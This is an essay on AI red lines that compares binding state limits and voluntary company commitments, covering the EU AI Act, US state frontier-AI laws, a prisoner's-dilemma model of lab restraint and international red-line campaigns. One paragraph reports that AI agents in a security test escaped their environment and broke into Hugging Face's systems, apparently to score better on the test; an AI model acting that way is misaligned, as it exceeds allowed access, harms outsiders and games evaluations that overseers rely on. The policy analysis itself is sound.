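# Democratic states and companies as regulators of AI: the case for state red lines and its limits

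## What a red line is and who sets them today

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, a red line is a limit meant to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it. Examples include a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour and a company's refusal to let customers use its model for weapons design. Elected governments and AI companies have both set such limits, and there is disagreement over which should have final authority. The dispute matters most for frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The same model can draft a school timetable or sort intelligence reports, so a limit on it affects many kinds of work.

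Product safety regulators have long used outright bans. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, note that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths. In AI, early calls for bans came from human rights bodies. In 2019, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, urged a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with human rights norms, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics later rejected mass surveillance and social scoring. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) likewise calls for bans on systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

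More recent proposals deal with catastrophic risks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, warns of engineered pandemics and a loss of human control, and urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments, lists four areas of concern: offensive cyber capabilities, help for non-experts who want biological or chemical weapons, manipulation large enough to undermine democratic processes, and loss of control over highly autonomous systems.

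In most regulation, the regulator weighs a product's benefits against its risks and allows the product on conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended this approach to California, saying that interventions should "balance the technology's benefits and material risks". With a red line, the lawmaker does the weighing once, in advance, and nobody may reopen it later for a tempting case. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, combines the two methods. It bans a short list of practices, and it admits "high-risk" systems to the market if their makers meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. In practice, few red lines are absolute. The EU's ban on live biometric identification by police in public places has exceptions, for instance for finding abducted people.

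### Use limits and development limits

A use limit is a red line on what people may do with an AI system. Common examples are bans on using AI for mass surveillance of public spaces and for impersonating a real person. The system may well be capable of both, and the limit binds anyone who would use it for either.

A development limit is a red line on what anyone may build or train, or on what a system may be able to do. One example is requiring developers to build models that refuse to help with biological weapons, no matter who asks or how cleverly they ask. Another is banning systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval.

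*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, draws a similar distinction between unacceptable "uses" and unacceptable "behaviours", and applies both to surveillance. Under a use limit, an AI agent could be capable of tracking the neighbours, but its owner is forbidden to tell it to. Under a limit on behaviour, the agent must be unable to track them, even when tracking would help with a legitimate task its owner has given it, such as home security. An authority can usually enforce a use limit only after somebody has misused a system. A limit on behaviour binds the developer before release, and the essay proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems comply.

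In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, as nudification apps do, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A person or firm that uses an AI system breaks the rule only by using it for that purpose. A company that sells one breaks the rule if it intends the system for that purpose, or if it leaves out reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The safeguards clause affects how companies design their products, but the regulation's preamble still allows them to develop the underlying capability as long as they do not put it on the market without safeguards. The bans are therefore still limits on use, with an added duty on sellers.

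### What makes a limit binding

Whether a limit binds depends on who can change it, who checks that the company complies, and what happens if the company doesn't.

Only the EU's legislators can change the text of the EU AI Act's prohibitions. National authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, check compliance. They began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Where the AI Office supervises a company directly, it can demand access to the company's AI systems, inspect its premises and fine it. The prohibitions are therefore binding limits, meaning limits in law that someone other than the regulated party can enforce.

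A voluntary commitment is a limit that a company announces and can change or withdraw without legal penalty. The company also decides whether outsiders may check its compliance. A breach can damage the company's reputation, and perhaps drive away customers or staff, but brings no fine. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 technology organisations signed in connection with the 2024 Seoul AI summit, are an example.

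Companies set most of their own limits in two kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. The company can cut off a customer who breaks the policy, but the customer has little say if the company changes it. A safety framework is a company's published account of the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, such as giving real help with a pathogen.

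Two recent laws give companies' promises legal force in different ways. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's 2026 regulation is stricter on this point. A company under investigation may offer commitments, and the AI Office may make them binding by decision, after which the company no longer controls the text and can be fined for a breach.

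### Governments and companies in several roles

Governments buy AI as well as making laws about it. Government buyers may want a contract term called "any lawful use", which lets them use a model for anything the law does not forbid, even if the company's usage policy would otherwise rule it out. Governments are also military users with their own means of pressure. In the United States these include the supply chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. Governments also promote their home industries and employ evaluators. Randolph and Rotenberg note that the United States and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes to monitor advanced systems.

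A single statute can combine these roles. SB 53 opens with a finding that California leads the world in AI innovation, and it creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to foster research and innovation. The act also defers to the federal government as a customer. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

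A frontier developer likewise has several roles. It builds the model, sells it, writes the terms on which others may use it, and tests whether it is dangerous. Under SB 53, the developer itself defines the thresholds at which a capability counts as a possible catastrophic risk, assesses its model against them, and reviews the result when deciding whether to deploy. The testers therefore work for the same company as the people who need the sales. The usual remedy is an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far such evaluators took part, but does not require them to commission an audit.

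### The main rules as of December 2026

The table sets out the principal rules and commitments. The text of the original EU prohibitions is the one that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces.

| Rule | Applies from | Main content | Forbids, or requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Harmful manipulation; exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability; social scoring; predicting crime from profiling alone; untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases; inferring emotions at work or in education; biometric sorting by traits such as race or belief; live biometric identification by police in public places | Forbids, with exceptions |
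| EU AI Act, 2026 additions | 2 December 2026 | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | Forbids |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Requires disclosure, and compliance with the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration with a state office | Requires disclosure, and compliance with the company's own framework |
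| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | Requires disclosure, compliance with the company's own framework and outside verification |
| Company usage policies | Whenever the company chooses | Uses closed to customers | Forbid customers certain uses; the company can change them |
| Company safety frameworks | Whenever the company chooses, unless a law requires one | Tests, thresholds and planned responses | Can include a promise to hold back a model; enforceable only where a law makes them so |

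The three US state laws apply to much the same companies. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. DLA Piper (2026) describes all three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois.

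These laws mostly make companies report on such risks. Unlike a prohibition, a disclosure duty leaves the decision to act with the company. Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives dangerous help with pathogens. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of that finding no later than the day of release, but it does not forbid the release. If the developer's own framework permits release at that level of risk, the developer can go ahead without breaching the statute, though it may still face lawsuits under other law.

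The state laws do contain some prohibitions, but these protect the flow of information. California and New York forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California forbids retaliation against safety staff who report dangers. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and a developer can file it whether or not its model is safe.

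New York's original RAISE Act had come closer to a red line. It forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly independent audit. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law dropped both. Illinois then adopted the audit requirement in July 2026, but not the prohibition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification. Some other state laws target particular uses. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists TRAIGA in Texas and SB 243 in California among measures against harms such as the manipulation of children. It also counts RAISE among the laws that prohibit, which is true of the original act but not the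 amended one.

The European prohibitions are real red lines, but nearly all of them belong to the human rights tradition. None of the ten bans training a model above a certain level of capability or mentions biological weapons or loss of control. The table therefore contains no legislated limit on development for the catastrophic risks that the *Global Call* describes. The closest equivalent is a promise in a company's own safety framework, which is enforceable under the state laws only while the company keeps it in the framework.

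### Regulatory capacity

A well-drafted prohibition can still fail if no one can apply it. Regulatory capacity is the information, expertise, legal power, independence and speed needed to make a rule work.

A regulator first needs information, because it cannot act on a danger it doesn't know about. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, and the reporting duties in the state laws are meant to reduce it. A regulator also needs the expertise to judge the information it receives. A summary of a bioweapons test is of little use to an office where nobody can tell a rigorous test from a weak one. New York has assigned this work to a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and the EU's AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors.

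A regulator's legal power consists of what it can demand and what it can stop. The AI Office can order a company to correct a breach and can impose daily penalties until the company complies. California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, but SB 53 does not authorize anyone to halt a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

Independence means that the regulator can act against the wishes of the firms and of politicians who favour them. Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator loses that independence and comes to serve the firms it regulates. New York charges the cost of its office to the large frontier developers, which gives the office income outside general taxation but makes it depend on the companies it oversees.

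Speed is the ability to change a rule as technology changes. California's SB 53 sets its computing threshold in the statute. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. In Europe, the ban on nudification apps began to apply 28 months after the AI Act entered into force.

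## The case for binding limits set by elected governments

Many people want elected legislatures to have the final word on what AI companies may build and sell, even though legislatures are slow and often lack technical staff. They offer four arguments, based on legitimacy, external harm, collective action and enforcement. A reader can reject one and still accept the others. Some of the arguments justify a fine or a tax more easily than a ban, and some would justify limits set by a dictatorship as well as by a democracy.

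### Legitimacy

The argument from legitimacy starts from the principle that people who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether others may impose it on them. Frontier AI imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, including people who have never used a chatbot. They can vote lawmakers out of office, but they cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company. Lawmakers should therefore set the limits that bind everyone.

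In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and offered a plan for regulating the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to Amodei being the one to decide. Karpf argued that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that even a sincere executive should not hold so much power. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took a similar view that month, warning the Human Rights Council that a few men control AI with almost nothing to restrain them, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

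Chief executives answer to boards, which can dismiss them, and to customers and staff, who can leave. But shareholders vote in proportion to their money, and a person who owns no shares and buys no AI products has no influence of this kind.

OpenAI accepts much of the argument. Its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. Under its detailed proposals, however, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The company would therefore still decide whether to sell a dangerous model, although elected officials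 would write the procedure.

The legitimacy argument is weaker across national borders. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. CIVICUS's *AI governance* (2026), an interview with the AI policy researcher Caio Machado, recounts that OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier. Staff banned the account but did not tell the police because, according to OpenAI, the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting them. The company has since changed that threshold. The people of Tumbler Ridge had no say in either threshold, but they would have had no say in an American statute either. The case supports a Canadian law, which does not yet exist, or an international agreement.

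This case does not depend on what voters currently want, though a law with no public support would not last long. Beier and MacCarthy argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026) that many Americans distrust AI and that only swift action by Congress can restore trust. A City Journal article that favours self-regulation cites an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI. Neither source shows how much support a particular limit has, since a person can distrust AI and oppose new laws, or have no faith in either party and still want a ban on AI-designed weapons.

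### External harm

A frontier developer collects the revenue from its model but would pay for only part of the damage the model could do. The rest would be what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Anyone who pays for only part of a harm has too little reason to prevent it. If this reasoning is right, a developer left to itself will choose less safety than the public would, so somebody outside the company has to set the level of safety.

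In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to score better on the test. Hugging Face had no part in the test. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws cited such incidents in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) and warned that much of the public's digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably control their models.

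Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, one of them from the government of British Columbia. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage to society is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion because it can lose at most $50 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer twice its expected loss.

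The figures are invented, but industry leaders discuss damage on that scale. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, calls market incentives "imperfect proxies for the public interest" because competition pushes companies to move quickly and spend too little on safety. Developers also have selfish reasons to be careful, as the essay acknowledges, because a catastrophic failure would ruin a company's reputation and lead to regulation. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, a 2024 Brookings piece co-written by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, describes the result of this competition as a race to the bottom,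 in which some firms cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the consequences.

Lawsuits also work badly when nobody can trace the harm to one defective product. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, distinguish between risks that come from a system's own capabilities and risks that come from its interaction with society. Their example is software that helps judges decide on bail. Software trained on racially biased data will repeat the bias, and a defendant could complain of that. But if judges hand over more and more of their judgement to the software, the public may lose confidence in the courts, and it is hard to see who would sue over that or for how much.

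Harm to third parties is a good argument for some kind of outside control but a weaker one for red lines. The standard remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes it pay, through a tax, compulsory insurance or stricter liability, which lets a developer that pays carry on. An outright ban makes sense where nobody could pay for the damage or undo it. The argument therefore supports a red line on AI help with engineering a pandemic much better than one on biased bail software.

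### Collective action

A company that wants to hold back may be unable to while its rivals keep going. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs, A and B, must each decide whether to respect a red line, such as a ban on building systems that improve themselves without human approval. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each lab overall.

| | B holds the line | B crosses it |
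|---|---|---|
| **A holds the line** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A crosses it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B holds the line, lab A gets 3 by holding and 5 by crossing. If B crosses, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by crossing. Crossing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both labs cross and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. A promise to hold does not help, because each lab still gets more by breaking it.

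Suppose a government penalises any lab that crosses. The expected penalty, p, is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the lab has to pay it. If the other lab holds, crossing is worth 5 − p and holding is worth 3, so holding is better when p is above 2. If the other lab crosses, crossing is worth 1 − p and holding is worth 0, so holding is better when p is above 1. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes holding the better choice whatever the other lab does. Both labs then hold and get 3 each without paying a penalty, which is why a company could sincerely ask for a law that threatens to punish it.

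If the penalty is too small, each lab may want to be the only one that crosses the line. With p at 1.5, a lab that crosses alone gets 3.5, more than the 3 it gets if neither crosses. But if both cross, each gets −0.5, less than the 0 a lab gets by holding back while its rival crosses. The chance of detecting a breach matters as much as the size of the fine. A fine of 10 is large enough if it lands on one offender in four, which makes the expected penalty 2.5, but not if it lands on one in ten, which makes the expected penalty 1.

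A critic could challenge the example's assumption that labs choose only once. Real labs choose again with every new model and can retaliate against a rival that crosses the line. A lab that crosses it gains 2 in that round, but if its rival then stops cooperating, it loses 2 in every later round. Labs can therefore sustain restraint without a government if they spot breaches quickly and value each round more than half as much as the one before. This objection is weaker if AI speeds up its own development, because the first lab to cross the line might get so far ahead that no rival could retaliate.

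The example also assumes that a lab would rather cross alone than have every lab hold. A lab that fears the consequences of crossing might value crossing alone at only 2. Labs like this would each hold as long as they were sure the others were holding. They would need a trustworthy way to check on one another, but they wouldn't need fines.

### What the companies say about slowing down alone

AI companies have described their own position in much the same terms. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause in development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

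On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the labs want a neutral, government-backed body to verify any slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at the same time.

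The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. An early count quoted by thezvi found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4% of the three companies' staff. The letter is good evidence of what many senior people think, but little evidence of what the other 96% think.

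The statements became more urgent in September. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI systems do what people intend, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said they agreed. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would commit to similar oversight. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out a plan for legislation.

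The statements fit the collective-action argument closely, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the comparison explicitly. But they fit equally well with labs that would hold back voluntarily if they could check on their rivals. They are also easy to make. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal was not a genuine call to slow down, and that a slowdown was impossible because Musk would never agree to one. Musk did agree three months later, though only in a post on X. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. In its June blueprint, OpenAI supports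 yearly audits, but in a federal law that would override the states' own frontier safety rules.

Even sincere companies might have trouble making a deal among themselves. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust law as one obstacle. Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to produce less, since the agreement may protect profits as well as the public. If a legislature sets the limit, the companies do not need an agreement with each other.

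The US government, however, did not want to set binding limits. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. He was describing the same dilemma that labs face, but between countries. A national law can change the incentives of the companies it covers, but there is no world government to fine the United States or China for crossing a red line first.

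### Enforcement

A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that make it. The danger may come from a company that never signed, one that signed and later changed its mind, or a criminal group. A limit meant to hold for everyone therefore needs to be enforced by a state, which can search premises, seize assets, stop sales and imprison people.

In *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, Kalniņa and Noyes of Harvard's ethics centre see useful roles for companies, charities, universities and individuals, but note that only governments have the legal authority to act against people who use AI maliciously. Voluntary schemes have clear gaps in practice. thezvi noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the July letter. Machado told CIVICUS that OpenAI's new promise on reporting threats to the police does not bind its competitors, and that no independent body can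 penalise OpenAI for breaking it.

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive aimed at Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for several weeks, and later that summer officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An industry pledge could not have held back an unwilling company. But Nolan described the administration as restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it improvised regulation. Government power of this kind can stop a release without setting a red line that companies can look up beforehand or that anyone else can rely on.

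*Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the US think tank Third Way, would set a standing rule that developers must submit their models for review and cannot sell any that fail. At present, developers choose whether to let CAISI test their models and can withdraw at any time. Third Way adds that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing, so Congress would have to fund the reviews as well as require them.

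The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, setting up a security review for advanced models in August and backing an accord with the industry in the autumn. Wheeler argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is more hopeful about the accord, but only if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it up.

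### Why a democracy and not just any state

An expected penalty above 2 changes the labs' choice no matter who imposes it. The arguments from collective action and enforcement therefore apply to limits set by an autocracy as well as those set by a democracy, and perhaps more strongly, because an autocrat can act without waiting for a vote or a court. China has had binding, state-backed rules for generative AI since August 2023. Allen and colleagues describe them as requiring AI services to reflect socialist core values and forbidding them to generate content that subverts state power. These rules protect the government itself, among other things.

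The need to prevent external harm only partly supports having elected governments in particular set the limits, because any government can make a developer pay for damage to third parties. But a ruler whom nobody can remove has less reason to care about damage to people without influence, and even less to care about damage from the state's own use of AI.

Only the argument from legitimacy requires a democracy, and it requires more than elections. Elections let the people who bear the risk dismiss lawmakers who set a limit badly. But a regulator can also overstep between elections, so companies and citizens need to be able to challenge it in court. Voters need a free press to learn about failures, especially those that both the government and the company would rather keep quiet. People also need rights against the state, because officials may want to use AI in ways that a red line ought to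 forbid, such as mass surveillance. The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police, despite its exceptions, is a limit that governments placed on themselves.

Allen and colleagues argue that democracies should do more than set prohibitions. They build on the political philosopher Danielle Allen's theory of power-sharing liberalism, which holds that a just society needs political equality, inclusive institutions and wide participation in decisions. From this they conclude that a government should block bad actors and reduce harm, but should also steer AI towards public goods, train people and strengthen democracy's ability to direct technology. A legislature that only passed a few bans would leave most decisions about AI with the small number of executives and investors who make them now.

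Elected governments can also undo their own red lines. Elections let voters correct bad limits, but they can also bring in a majority that repeals good ones, and lawmakers can change their minds between elections. New York, for example, removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the ban applied. A red line should hold whatever the benefit of crossing it, but an ordinary statute lasts only as long as a majority supports it. A treaty is harder to undo because a country that leaves has to answer to the other members.

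### The campaign for international red lines

Scientists proposed international limits before the politicians did. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading AI researchers, issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The participants agreed on five lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
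- take actions to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The ban on deception matters because regulators could not enforce the other red lines without it. The participants also proposed a way to make countries comply. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and an international audit would check each country's rules. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. This loss is the penalty in the payoff example, and the other countries impose it together because no world government can.

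Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with Gabriel Wang of the civil society group AI4NGO, explains that the campaign left the final list of red lines to scientists and diplomats but offered examples of limits on both use and development. The use limits would keep AI out of nuclear command and control, lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring and mass surveillance, and would forbid passing an AI off as a human. The development limits would stop the release of systems that can disrupt critical infrastructure, help build weapons of mass destruction or improve themselves without authorisation.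 Operators would also have to be able to shut down any system immediately.

Wang said that a future treaty should include a clear list of prohibited uses and behaviours, a way to verify compliance that auditors can check, and an independent body to monitor and enforce it. Wang suggested that states could endorse first proposals at the AI summit in India in early 2026 and consult more widely at a UN dialogue in Geneva. By the end of the year, they could pass a UN resolution or issue a joint ministerial statement to open treaty negotiations. Even on this plan, governments would only have begun negotiating by the *Global Call*'s deadline for a working agreement with robust enforcement.

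International meetings in 2026 did not produce an agreement on controlling AI. In July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls, as Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. At the General Assembly in September, President Trump said his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same session, President Macron of France called for the capacity to audit AI models, but also said that every region should develop its own.

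In late November, Guterres was still asking countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Governments had no such agreement in early December, less than four weeks before the *Global Call*'s deadline. By then Guterres had set a later target of late 2027, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

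## The case for limits set by companies, and how those limits have held

Supporters of self-regulation can agree that frontier models endanger outsiders and still expect companies to write better limits than legislatures do, because companies know their systems, can act within days and control the product. This argument does not assume that AI executives are unusually virtuous.

### Why companies might write better limits

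A developer watches a model through months of training and sees failures that the public never hears about. Officials usually get access only shortly before release, if at all. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some advocates of public oversight accept part of the argument. Wong writes in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, an essay for a University of Toronto institute, that policymakers rarely have the relevant skills in such a technical field.

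Companies can also change a rule quickly. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI revised its threshold for telling the police about a dangerous user, while Canada still has no law on the matter. A company can apply a new rule in every country where it sells, which no national legislature can do. Wong gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta set the board up quickly, and it can rule quickly without being tied to one country's laws.

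A company can build a limit into the model itself. A law against helping terrorists make nerve gas mostly works through courts, after someone has committed or attempted a crime, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse to help. It can also add a classifier, a second program that reads the conversation and blocks a dangerous answer if the model fails to refuse. These safeguards apply to every request, including those from people the police will never identify. But they depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with enough skill can remove the refusals.

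The last advantage is that a company can abandon a bad rule without waiting for a legislature. If models below SB 53's computing threshold become as dangerous as larger ones, the law will not cover them until California's legislature acts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists similar benefits of voluntary commitments. Companies can try different methods, aim at something other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one standard across countries with different legal systems. The paper then criticises how such commitments work in practice.

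Flexibility is also a weakness, because a company can loosen a rule in a day as easily as it can tighten one. Voluntary rules can also become hard to change. Wong warns that governments may turn industry standards into law, along with the corporate priorities that shaped them. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring developers to obey frameworks they wrote themselves.

### Why a company might keep its word

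A developer that breaks a limit can lose customers and staff and pay more for insurance, even when no law requires the limit. A hospital or bank will hesitate to let an AI agent into its systems if the same developer's agents have broken into someone else's. Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival, and the 1,200 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" showed their employers that many staff care about safety. Insurers have their own money at stake, so they can require tests before covering a developer and raise its premiums after an accident.

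Lawsuits add to the pressure. Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating a California computer fraud law and argue that its agents' autonomy does not excuse it.

These pressures are real, but liability is a poor example of self-regulation because the state's courts enforce it. Liability is also uncertain. Anthropic told investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm done by chatbots, and a company that cannot predict its liability may take too little care or too much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that reducing the risks will require strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

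Wong notes that doctors and lawyers effectively regulate themselves in many countries and maintain high standards. She contrasts them with social media companies, which governments left largely alone, with worse results. A professional body can usually stop a bad doctor from practising, but an AI company such as Anthropic cannot stop a competitor such as xAI from releasing a model.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed filling this gap with a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). By September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a federal agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers.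 It can fine or expel its members, and most firms that deal with the public must join. An AI body with the same powers would need a law behind it, so it would go well beyond a voluntary commitment.

### How a safety framework works

Most company limits on catastrophic risk are in safety frameworks. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) give the general pattern. Signatories promised to publish a framework, define in advance the level of risk they would not accept, and keep their models below it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how this works for biological weapons.

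The developer first sets a capability threshold. OpenAI counted a model as having "high" biological capability if it could give meaningful help to people with only basic technical training who wanted to create a known biological threat. Almost any model can explain what a virus is, so a framework has to distinguish that from help that would let someone succeed who would otherwise have failed.

Next, the developer tests the model. It might start with automated questions about laboratory methods and then ask biologists to judge the model's answers. A more demanding test gives one group of novices the model and another group only internet access, and compares how far each gets with a harmless task that needs similar skills. Testers need to be persistent, because if they give up after a few refusals, they may conclude that the model lacks an ability that a patient criminal could draw out of it.

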